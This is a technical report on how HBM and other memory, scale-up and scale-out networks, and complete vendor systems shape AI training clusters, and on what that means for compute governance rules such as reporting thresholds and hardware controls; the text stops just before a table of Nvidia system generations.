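# Memory, networking and vendor systems in AI training clusters, and their role in compute governance

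## The parts of a training cluster around the accelerator

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to produce one AI model. Its accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs. Each accelerator needs memory to supply it with data and a network to connect it to the hundreds or thousands of others working on the same model. Vendors increasingly sell the accelerators, memory and network together as one machine. The parts around the accelerator affect how fast a cluster can train, and governments have begun to write rules about some of them.

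A modern AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights (or parameters). Training sets these weights. The cluster runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A large run repeats these steps for weeks.

Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a user's question. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides it into two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole question at once, which resembles training and keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reads the weights from memory again at each step, so memory speed usually limits how fast decode runs.

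### Speed, delay and size

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, lists three hardware limits on any program: how many operations the processor can do per second, how many bytes it can move per second, and how many bytes its memory can hold. In AI, the operations are mostly FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does per second.

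Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory or a link moves per second. Latency is the delay before a piece of data arrives, however much data follows it. In a worked problem in *How to Think About TPUs*, from the same textbook, a byte takes about one microsecond to reach the neighbouring chip on Google's TPU v5e, and sending 17 megabytes through two links takes 170 microseconds. The delay is a very small part of that time, but it would be nearly all of the time for a ten-kilobyte message, whose data would take only a tenth of a microsecond to transfer. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, found the same pattern on a working cluster, where fixed overheads took up most of the time for small messages and only large messages could use the full bandwidth.

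Memory makers quote bandwidth in bytes per second (B/s), while network makers usually quote bits per second (b/s). One byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gb/s network link carries 50 GB/s. Even vendors mix up the two units. Nvidia's 2026 description of the Vera Rubin platform gives the network speed per accelerator as 1,600 Gb/s and then, in brackets, as two times 800 GB/s, which would be eight times as much.

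### One training step

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents a mid-sized cluster in unusual detail. Lablup, a software company, runs the cluster jointly with SK Telecom, Nvidia and two other firms. The cluster has 63 servers, 60 for training and three as spares, each with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. In the second half of 2025, the developer Upstage used it to train a language model with 102 billion weights.

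The training data starts out on a shared storage system. Each server here has about 2 TB of its own RAM. This is DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which loses its contents without power. At the start of a run, each server copies about 200 GB of data and saved model state from storage into its RAM, which takes about 25 minutes. Storage traffic then drops to almost nothing, except for a short burst about every two hours when the servers save a copy of the model's state.

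Training on text puts little load on storage because text is small. In the main phase of training, one step used 13,440 passages of roughly 4,000 tokens each, or 55 million tokens. At four bytes a token, that is about 220 MB for the entire cluster. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) estimates the bandwidth a server needs by multiplying its number of accelerators by the samples each consumes per second and the bytes per sample. Faster accelerators raise that product, and so would training on video instead of text.

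The tokens go from server RAM to the accelerator's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon) stacked vertically beside the accelerator in the same package. Each B200 has 192 GB of HBM. The connection between server RAM and HBM is slow. *How To Scale Your Model* puts it at 16 GB/s on the TPU v4, close to a hundred times slower than the HBM itself. Data that the accelerator needs constantly therefore has to stay in HBM. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), the weights, the activations (intermediate results) and the optimizer state (a running record that the training method keeps for each weight) take up most of that memory during training.

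Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A TPU copies a block of weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into a smaller, faster memory on the processor, multiplies it with a block of data, and writes the result back to HBM. While it multiplies one block, it fetches the next. If fetching takes longer than multiplying, the arithmetic units sit idle.

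Upstage's model would not fit in one accelerator. At two bytes a weight, its 102 billion weights alone take up 204 GB, which is more memory than a B200 has. Engineers have to split such a model across several accelerators. One method cuts each matrix into slices and gives each accelerator in a server one slice. Each accelerator then produces only a partial result, and the accelerators must combine these results before the next stage of the calculation can begin. This happens many times within a training step. The traffic runs over the scale-up network, the very fast links that join accelerators within a server or a rack (the cabinet that holds the servers). Nvidia's version is called NVLink.

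Once the model has made its predictions, the calculation runs backwards through it and yields the gradient: for each weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the change to make. Upstage kept six full copies of the model, each spread over ten servers, and gave each copy a different share of the passages. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) describes the principle. Each copy calculates gradients on its own data, the copies combine them, and all of them apply the same update, so they remain identical. In the simplest version, with N copies, a gradient g from each copy and a small step size η, every weight w changes to

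w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

A cluster needs a good network because of the sum in the brackets. Computing it requires an all-reduce, in which many accelerators add up their partial results and each receives the total. At two bytes per weight, one full set of gradients takes up another 204 GB, roughly 900 times the size of the text used in the step. The gradients have to travel between servers over the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the route. Data leaves one accelerator's HBM through a network interface card (NIC), the device that connects a server or accelerator to the network. It passes through switches, which forward data from any of their ports to any other, and enters another accelerator's HBM through a second NIC. The transfer doesn't use the server's main processor or RAM.

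On the cluster that Lablup describes, the connections get much slower as the distance grows:

| Connection | Rated speed | GB/s per accelerator, one way |
|---|---|---|
| HBM to the accelerator's processor | 8 TB/s | 8,000 (reads and writes together) |
| Scale-up network | 1.8 TB/s, both directions together | 900 |
| Scale-out network | 400 Gb/s per accelerator | 50 |
| Storage network | 200 Gb/s per server | about 3 |

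This layout is not specific to Nvidia. The AMD cluster of Anthony and colleagues also has eight accelerators per server, each with 192 GB of HBM and its own 400 Gb/s NIC, along with 2 TB of RAM per server and a separate storage network. Anthony and colleagues explain that the network inside each server has to be fast because the arithmetic speed of accelerators has grown far more quickly than the bandwidth between servers, so the heaviest traffic has to stay on the short links inside.

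All the accelerators need the combined gradient before they can continue, so one slow server can stall the entire run. Engineers try to reduce the waiting by sending some results while the accelerators are still calculating others. According to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, the speed of a whole cluster depends on how well this works. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from the company Hugging Face, describes how engineers can also trade computation, communication and memory against one another. For instance, a program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. A cluster that is short of one resource may therefore still train the same model, only more slowly, which complicates any attempt to control AI through a single part.

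### Why "non-chip components" is a misleading name

Memory, networks and complete systems all contain chips, so the term "non-chip components", which is sometimes used for them, is literally wrong. DRAM dies are chips, HBM stacks are made of them, and switches and NICs have chips of their own. Nvidia introduced Vera Rubin as a platform of six chips and later added a seventh. Of the original six, only one is a GPU. Another is a general-purpose processor, and the other four handle networking and related work such as storage and security.

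These parts are grouped together because they are not the accelerator's own processor, though the distinction is a bit blurry. The scale-up switches in Vera Rubin do some of the adding in an all-reduce, and HBM shares a package with the processor. Anyone who buys a finished accelerator therefore gets the memory with it, so a separate rule on HBM can only affect stacks sold before they are packaged with the processor.

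### Compute governance and its four properties

Compute governance is the use of rules or technical measures on computing hardware to influence who can build or run AI, and how. Later work mostly builds on the case made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that governments can use hardware to see who is developing advanced AI, steer capacity towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. It argues that this is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and is produced by a very concentrated supply chain.

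Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and space. One of Nvidia's DGX servers, with eight H100 accelerators (a 2022 model), draws about 10 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s therefore draws over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building and a grid connection large enough to support it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it.

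Hardware is excludable because it is physical. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can easily be copied by anyone once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their ratings. Sastry and colleagues list four ratings: operations per second, chip-to-chip bandwidth, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The last three describe memory or networking, so the usual measures of an accelerator's performance already cover the parts around it.

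The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. These figures are several years old and concern processors. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls is getting shorter.

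Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI on four properties. They rate compute "high" on all four, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These ratings are the judgement of people who favour compute governance, though the broad contrast between physical goods and copyable ones is hard to dispute.

US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, included network speed in its legal definition of a reportable cluster. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 Gb/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cluster that Lablup describes has four times that network speed per accelerator, but would fall short of the computing threshold by a factor of about twenty, assuming Nvidia's figure of 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second for an accelerator of that generation. The network threshold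 was therefore low, and probably did more to exclude loose collections of machines than to identify frontier clusters.

Of the four properties, excludability seems to carry over to memory, networks and vendor systems, since two clusters cannot use the same memory stack or switch at once. Quantifiability seems to as well, as long as bits and bytes are not confused. Detectability is more doubtful, because a crate of memory modules or cables does not draw megawatts of power and could be going to any ordinary data centre. The number of suppliers has to be checked part by part. A control also works only if developers cannot easily do without the part. For compute as a whole, Sastry and colleagues point to the amount used in training notable models, which has doubled about every six months. For a given memory or link, it depends on how much speed a developer loses by working around the shortage.

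Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Design documents give rated speeds, which are maximums. These ratings can be used to calculate the least time a training step could take, under assumptions that may not hold. Tests and operating records come from real machines, but few operators publish them. Production and price data show who makes a part and how scarce it is, but not what a buyer would do without it. The results of export rules are the closest evidence to a test of the policy itself, although much else changes at the same time. Training experiments over slow links show what is possible at the sizes researchers have tried. Engineering studies of verification can show that a measure works in a prototype, but less often that it would work against an owner who wants to cheat.

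## Memory: what the standards and data sheets specify

JEDEC, the main standards body for the memory industry, publishes the designs that let one company's memory work with another's processor. Memory makers publish ratings for their own products. Three companies supply HBM for the leading accelerators: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their ratings now well exceed the standard.

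### How an HBM stack is built

The maker etches narrow holes through the silicon of a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It then grinds the wafer until the dies are very thin, about 30 micrometres in one of SK hynix's HBM3 products, and cuts them apart.

Next, the maker stacks 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies and connects the TSVs of each die to those of the next, usually with tiny solder bumps. The base die, at the bottom, carries signals into and out of the stack and contains test circuits. Samsung (2026) makes the base die of its HBM4 in a 4-nanometre process, the kind that chipmakers use for advanced processors.

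The finished stacks go to the company that packages the accelerator. It sets the processor and several stacks side by side on an interposer, a flat piece of silicon with very fine wiring. It then mounts the assembly on a larger base that connects to the circuit board. Ma and Patterson count four stacks on Nvidia's V100, five on the A100 and H100, and eight on the Blackwell and Rubin generations.

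An HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 connections, or pins. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires into so small a space, but a silicon interposer can, and its wires are only a few millimetres long. JEDEC has since developed a variant called SPHBM4 that doesn't need the interposer. According to JEDEC, it puts the same DRAM dies on a different base die, which a packager can mount on a standard organic substrate. SPHBM4 has only 512 data pins, so each has to run at 32 Gb/s to match HBM4's bandwidth. It could ease a shortage of interposers, but it still needs the same stacks of DRAM.

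### Why a short, wide connection saves power

Most server RAM comes as DDR5 modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots near the server's main processor. A module has 64 data pins. At 6.4 Gb/s per pin, it moves

64 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 51 GB/s

An HBM4 stack moves 1,638 GB/s with its pins running at 6.4 Gb/s, the same speed as the DDR5 module's, because it has 32 times as many data pins. The standard divides the stack's connection into 32 independent channels, each as wide as a DDR5 module's data connection.

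Ma and Patterson estimate that the module draws 12 watts and the stack 40. Matching the stack's bandwidth would take 32 modules, which would draw 384 watts.

Distance explains much of the difference. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, which takes energy that grows with the wire's length and the square of the voltage. A signal that crosses several centimetres of circuit board and a plug-in connector also gets distorted, so the chips at each end need stronger transmitters and extra circuits to correct the distortion. A weaker signal is enough over a few millimetres of interposer. HBM4 allows signalling voltages of 0.7 to 0.9 volts, compared with 1.1 volts for DDR5.

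LPDDR, the low-power memory that phones use, moves 17 GB/s per watt by Ma and Patterson's figures, compared with 4 for DDR5 and 41 for HBM4. LPDDR does this without a silicon interposer, so some of HBM's advantage over DDR5 must come from other things, such as low-power circuit design.

The same figures imply about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit moved for HBM4 and 29 for DDR5. These are fairly close to other estimates. *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) assumes 3.4 picojoules per bit for HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip, or 20 to 41 per bit, although its figure is for an old manufacturing process.

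Even with HBM, moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to Yu and colleagues, fetching one 16-bit number takes 54 picojoules, while multiplying it and adding the result to a total takes 0.38. A program would have to use each number about 140 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetch.

### Generations of HBM

Ma and Patterson list the maximum figures for each generation:

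| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gb/s per pin | GB/s per stack | Most dies per stack | Most GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

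HBM4's 2,048 pins at 8 Gb/s each carry 16,384 Gb/s, or 2,048 GB/s after dividing by eight, which JEDEC rounds to 2 TB/s. Until HBM4, all the growth in bandwidth per stack came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead, and its standard speed per pin is lower than that of the fastest HBM3E.

Bandwidth and capacity per stack have both grown sixteenfold since 2013. Accelerators' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that from 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI training uses shorter numbers, for which arithmetic speed has probably risen even more.

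Products that suppliers now ship or have sent to customers as samples are considerably faster than the 2 TB/s in the standard. In the next table, the third column shows each speed multiplied by 2,048 pins, and the last shows the supplier's advertised bandwidth.

| Product | Gb/s per pin | Calculated TB/s | Advertised TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung HBM4, steady speed | 11.7 | 3.0 | |
| Samsung HBM4, top speed | 13 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
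| Micron HBM4 | over 11 | over 2.8 | over 2.8 |
| Samsung HBM4E, steady speed | 14 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Samsung HBM4E, top speed | 16 | 4.1 | |
| SK hynix HBM4E, top speed | 16 | 4.1 | over 4 |

HBM4 is in volume production. Samsung announced mass production in February 2026, and Micron (2026) began volume shipments in the first quarter. HBM4E, an extended version, was still at the sample stage when Samsung (2026) published its figures in May and when HotHardware's *SK Hynix Fires Back In The AI Memory Race* reported SK hynix's figures.

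The advertised figures are arithmetically consistent but not comparable, because some use the top speed and others the steady speed. Samsung's 3.3 TB/s for HBM4 requires the top speed of 13 Gb/s, whereas its 3.6 TB/s for HBM4E matches the steady speed of 14 Gb/s. Comparing the two suggests that HBM4E is 9% faster, but the steady speed rose by 20%. The advertised figures also make SK hynix's HBM4E look faster than Samsung's, although both companies give the same top speed.

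Officials can use ratings to measure hardware only if the ratings mean the same thing. Officials setting a limit in TB/s per stack would have to specify which speed counts, because Samsung's HBM4 could reasonably be listed as 2.0, 3.0 or 3.3. The ratings also change quickly. In *삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현*, 박 (2026) reported in November that Samsung would present HBM4E running at 17 Gb/s per pin at a conference in February 2027. That speed would give about 4.35 TB/s per stack.

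### Alternatives to HBM

Developers who cannot get enough HBM might look to other kinds of memory. Ma and Patterson compare several of them in what they call a ballpark table. Their HBM4 runs at 6.4 Gb/s per pin, below the standard's maximum:

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | GB/s per watt | Smallest read (bytes) | Write endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 40 | 41 | 32 | high |
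| DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 12 | 4 | 64 | high |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 | 51 | 3 | 17 | 64 | high |
| High-bandwidth flash stack (proposed) | 512 | 1,638, reads only | under 80 | over 20 | 4,096 | low |

DDR5 and LPDDR are cheaper ways to get capacity, and both have improved since the products in the table. Micron (2026) has sent customers samples of a 256 GB DDR5 module that reaches 9.2 Gb/s per pin, or about 74 GB/s for the whole module. The module stacks its dies and connects them with TSVs, as HBM does. Stacking alone doesn't produce HBM's bandwidth, because the module still sends all its data through 64 data pins.

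LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, has started to replace DDR5 in some AI servers. Micron (2026) rates its 256 GB LPDDR5X module at a third of the power of standard server modules. A server processor can use eight of these modules, which together provide 2 TB of memory and up to 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth. One HBM4 stack has more bandwidth but less than a fiftieth of the capacity.

SRAM is the memory that chipmakers build into the processor. It is faster than HBM because the data travels a much shorter distance, and it doesn't wear out. Patel and Singh put the energy for an SRAM read at between a hundredth and a thousandth of that for off-chip DRAM. But SRAM takes up more space per bit, because it typically uses six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor. That space on the processor could otherwise hold arithmetic circuits.

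One design simulated in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) has 320 MB of extra SRAM per accelerator. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model takes up 746 GB, over two thousand times as much. Cerebras and Groq built processors that relied on SRAM alone, and Cerebras used an entire wafer for each one. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew these processors, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

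High-bandwidth flash is the most interesting alternative, though it is still mainly a proposal. The flash-memory company Sandisk introduced the idea in early 2025. The design would stack flash dies on a base die, as HBM does with DRAM, and each stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 36 GB for the HBM4 stacks now in volume production.

Its read speed is a target, far above what existing flash delivers. Son and colleagues note that sixteen dies of the fast flash now on sale deliver 87 GB/s (Samsung's) or 262 GB/s (Kioxia's), while Sandisk is aiming for 1,600 GB/s. In their simulations, a single accelerator with flash at the target speed could run models that need at least four accelerators with HBM4. Most of the benefit disappeared when they assumed 350 GB/s per stack, which is closer to current technology. Accelerators with this slower flash often handled fewer queries at once than those with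 HBM4, despite having more than twelve times the memory.

Writing is a bigger obstacle, especially for training. Son and colleagues assume that a stack can write about 16 GB/s, and Yu and colleagues assume 8 GB/s. Even at 16 GB/s, rewriting the whole stack would take 32 seconds. Flash cells also wear out, and both groups use a limit of about 100,000 rewrites. Son and colleagues found that storing the intermediate results of users' conversations in flash would exceed that limit within three years in most of the cases they simulated. Yu and colleagues' estimate of the flash's lifetime rose from one year to nearly fourteen when they scheduled queries so that the system could reuse stored results more often. Their simulator matched a real HBM system to within 4%, but neither group had a high-bandwidth flash device to test.

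Training changes every weight at every step and also writes large amounts of intermediate data, so high-bandwidth flash looks like a poor substitute for HBM in training, even if Sandisk reaches its target speed. Ma and Patterson recommend it instead for running finished models, whose weights stay fixed. If flash works for that purpose, a restriction on HBM could limit training more than it limits the use of existing models.

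### What server RAM does in a cluster

Server RAM can hold training data and checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's state from which a run restarts after a failure. Accelerators can copy their state to RAM and resume training while the server writes the copy to slower storage. The RAM is usually large enough for this. For example, Upstage's 102-billion-weight model has a state of about 1.4 TB, assuming 14 bytes per weight, a common allowance for the weights and optimizer state together. The ten servers that shared one copy of the model had 20 TB of RAM in total.

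A third use is overflow. When HBM is full, a program can move data it won't need for a while into server RAM and fetch it back later. The optimizer state suits this because training uses it only once per step. If the next data needed is known in advance, the program can fetch it while the accelerator works on something else. Yu and colleagues simulate this for inference, with a system that fetches stored results for one part of the model while it calculates another.

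Data in constant use cannot be kept in server RAM because the connection between server RAM and HBM is too slow. In Yu and colleagues' simulated server, the RAM has sixteen channels of 57.6 GB/s, supplying over 900 GB/s in total, but the connection to each accelerator carries only 63 GB/s in each direction. A B200 can read all 192 GB of its HBM in 24 milliseconds. Transferring the same amount from server RAM over that connection would take about three seconds, or 127 times as long.

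A faster connection would help until the RAM's own bandwidth became the limit. Even the fastest LPDDR5X system described above supplies less bandwidth than one HBM4 stack. A developer short of HBM can therefore use server RAM to fit a larger model onto a given number of accelerators, but usually at lower speed.

### Why HBM is hard to make

The capacity of a single DRAM die is growing slowly. According to Ma and Patterson, quadrupling the capacity of 2014's 8-gigabit dies will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold gains took three to six years. Makers who want more memory in a stack therefore have to add dies, and each one makes the stack harder to produce.

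One reason is yield, the share of finished products that work. A stack fails if any of its layers fails, and its good dies are usually lost too. If each layer independently succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers succeeds with probability pⁿ. In July 2026, *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported the results of Samsung's internal reliability tests. If all the losses came from stacking (a simplification), a 70% yield on twelve-layer stacks would mean that about 97% of layers succeed. At the same rate, 79% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 62% of sixteen-layer ones.

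A stack that fails once it is on the interposer can ruin a package that contains an expensive processor and several good stacks, so makers try to catch faults early. According to 박, Samsung's 17 Gb/s design includes circuits that check signal quality and detect sudden voltage drops while the dies are still on the wafer.

Heat is also a problem, because forty watts is a lot for a component that small and heat from the lower dies has to pass through the ones above to reach the cooler. Hot DRAM also loses its charge faster, so it has to spend more time refreshing. Samsung acknowledges that doubling the number of pins in HBM4 created power and heat problems, and claims that HBM4 dissipates heat 30% better than its HBM3E. *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, 2026) reported in July that industry sources expected heat to determine which maker would lead in the next high-capacity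 stacks.

The way a maker bonds the dies affects both heat and yield. SK hynix uses MR-MUF (mass reflow molded underfill), which melts the solder bumps to join the dies. It then fills the gaps between them with a protective material and cures it (TrendForce, 2026). The filling strengthens the stack and helps carry heat away. SK hynix says its HBM4E has 17% less thermal resistance than its HBM4. Hybrid bonding would join the dies' metal contacts directly, without solder bumps. That would make the stack thinner and help heat escape, but it requires extremely flat, clean surfaces, and its introduction keeps being delayed.

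Taller stacks are not always worthwhile. Micron has sent customers samples of sixteen-layer HBM4, but Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported in September that Nvidia was moving its planned Rubin Ultra accelerator from twelve layers to eight. Because the connection is equally wide at any stack height, an eight-layer stack has the same bandwidth as a twelve-layer one at the same speed per pin, and two-thirds of the capacity if the dies are the same. Samsung and SK hynix hope to begin shipping eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

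A maker that has solved all these problems still has to pass its customer's tests, a process known as qualification. The customer spends months checking whether sample stacks run at the required speed and temperature with its own accelerator, and places large orders only if they do. Samsung shipped its first HBM4E samples at the end of May 2026 and SK hynix followed in June. An industry official quoted in *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026) pointed out that neither company had yet announced that it had passed qualification or begun volume production. Samsung's stacks passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed in HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), though Samsung had not confirmed it.

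Besides making good DRAM, a new HBM producer, in China or anywhere else, has to master stacking, bonding and cooling, and then convince an accelerator company that its stacks are reliable. This helps explain why there are so few suppliers.

### Rated speed and sustained speed

A bandwidth rating assumes that every pin carries useful data all the time. Real systems fall short of this, partly because accelerator designers often run memory more slowly than the standard allows. Five HBM3 stacks at the maximum speed would give an H100 4.1 TB/s, but Nvidia announced it with 3 TB/s. Eight of the fastest HBM3E stacks would give 10 TB/s, but Nvidia rates the B200 at 8 TB/s.

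Suppliers may also rate their memory under conditions that differ from those in a data centre. Samsung says the 11.7 Gb/s figure for its HBM4 comes from tests in a complete package, which is fairly close to real use. Micron's figure of over 11 Gb/s comes from internal tests and trials with customers' test devices. Its claim of 20% better power efficiency comes from an internal calculator that assumes a particular mix of workloads.

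DRAM also has overheads that no rating includes. It has to pause regularly to refresh its contents, and it loses time when it switches between reading and writing or opens a new row of cells. HBM4 delivers at least 32 bytes per read, so a program that needs only 8 bytes from each of many scattered places wastes three-quarters of the bandwidth. Matrix multiplication is affected much less because it reads long, continuous blocks.

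Patel and Singh argue that for generating text, an accelerator's sustained memory bandwidth matters more than its peak arithmetic speed. Training reuses each number it fetches from memory many more times, so its speed depends less on memory bandwidth. If arithmetic or the network is limiting a training run, HBM with a higher rated bandwidth will not speed it up.

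## Networks and vendor systems: what the designs specify

A cluster's network design determines how fast accelerators can exchange results and how many can do so at full speed. Nvidia once bought much of its networking equipment from other companies, but now designs most of it itself.

### The scale-up network

NVLink is a set of electrical links between Nvidia GPUs. In a small system, the links can run directly from one GPU to another, but each GPU then has to divide its limited number of links among its neighbours. If each GPU instead connects all its links to switches, it can use its full bandwidth to reach any one GPU or spread it over all of them.

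Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has nine switch trays with four switch chips each. According to Nvidia, any of its 72 GPUs can reach any other with the same delay and bandwidth. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, and which ones a token will need isn't known in advance, so traffic comes in bursts between unpredictable pairs of GPUs.

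When the switches do part of an all-reduce, the GPUs have less to send. In a common method without such help, the GPUs form a ring and pass partial sums around it. To combine S bytes of results from N GPUs, each GPU has to send

2 × (N − 1) / N × S

bytes, which is 1.97 × S for 72 GPUs. If the switches do the adding, each GPU sends its S bytes once and receives the total once. That agrees with Nvidia's claim that the feature cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50%. The gain in speed is smaller. Nvidia puts it at up to 20% for calculations that slice matrices across GPUs, and adds that the result depends on the model and the way engineers divide it.

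### The scale-out network

The scale-out network's NICs use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets them bypass the servers' main processors. A program first registers the regions of memory that its NIC may use. The sending NIC then splits the data into packets, and the receiving NIC writes them directly to their destination in memory. In ordinary networking, the server's main processor handles the packets and copies the data between buffers, which would take up much of its time at the speeds AI clusters need.

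RDMA works best on a network that rarely loses packets. On InfiniBand, a device sends only when the next port has reported free buffer space, so switches don't discard packets for lack of room. Ordinary Ethernet switches discard packets when their buffers fill, and the sender has to transmit them again. This is a bigger problem in training than in most data-centre work, because thousands of GPUs start sending at the same moment and then all wait for the slowest transfer. Ethernet also traditionally keeps each connection on a single path. Training creates a few very large connections, and two of them can share one path while another path is idle.

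Ethernet for AI tries to fix both problems. In Nvidia's version, Spectrum-X, switches move traffic to less busy paths, and NICs slow their sending before queues build up. The underlying techniques are well established, but the claim that Spectrum-X gives predictable speed under real AI traffic is Nvidia's own.

A cluster too large for one switch needs several layers of them. In the usual two-layer design, each lower switch uses half its ports for NICs and half for links to the upper switches. If every switch has k ports, the upper switches can connect k lower ones, and the network can serve

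k × k/2 = k²/2

A two-layer network of switches with k ports each can serve up to k²/2 NIC ports at full speed. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch chip carries 102.4 Tb/s, or 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, so two layers can serve 8,192 NIC ports. A third layer raises the limit to k³/4, about 524,000, but adds switches, cables and delay. Engineers can also divide the same chip into 512 ports of 200 Gb/s, which lets two layers serve 131,072 NIC ports, but each NIC then has to spread its traffic over several parallel networks.

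These limits assume full bandwidth at every layer. Some operators save money by installing fewer switches in the upper layers, which leaves distant GPUs sharing less bandwidth than their NICs could use. An inspector who knows only the rating of a cluster's NICs therefore doesn't know how fast the whole cluster can communicate.

### The open alternatives

Nvidia owns NVLink and dominates the supply of InfiniBand. Its competitors and several of its largest customers have responded with two open standards. One of them, UALink, is for the scale-up network, and its backers include AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first UALink specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one network at 200 Gb/s per lane, and an accelerator can combine several lanes. AMD's first rack-scale system, Helios, sends UALink traffic over Ethernet hardware.

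Ultra Ethernet is a specification for the scale-out network. AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and others founded the consortium behind it in 2023 and published version 1.0 in June 2025. The specification lets a NIC spread the packets of one message over many paths and accept them in any order. It also lets the sender resend only lost packets, so the network doesn't have to be lossless.

Both standards are fairly new, and a specification doesn't show that products from different companies work well together. If they do, a government that wanted to control AI networks would have to deal with many more suppliers.

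### Copper, optics and co-packaged optics

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, and plain ones need no power of their own. However, the signal fades along the wire, and it fades over a shorter distance at higher speeds. At NVLink's current speed, copper reaches little further than the rack, which is one reason scale-up networks have stopped at the edge of the rack. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that an NVL72 rack contains about 5,000 copper cables, with a combined length of two miles.

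Optical fibre can carry the same data across a building. Each end usually has a transceiver, a plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light and back. Transceivers cost money, draw power and sometimes fail. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced the first 72-GPU rack in 2024, he said optical links inside it would have required another 20 kilowatts.

Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal no longer has to cross the circuit board to a socket at the edge. Nvidia says its version reduces signal loss from about 22 decibels to 4, gives "64x better signal integrity" and makes the network about five times as power-efficient. The first two figures describe the same improvement, because decibels are logarithmic and a reduction of 18 is a factor of about 63. The power saving would matter a great deal if it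 made optical links practical in the scale-up network, where bandwidth is much higher.

### From the DGX-1 to the 72-GPU rack

Nvidia's first complete AI computer was the DGX-1 of 2016. It contained eight P100 GPUs with 16 GB of HBM each. NVLink connected each GPU directly to four others, so data for the remaining three had to take an indirect route. Nvidia introduced a separate NVLink switch in 2018 with the 16-GPU DGX-2. These are the main steps since, from Nvidia's specifications:

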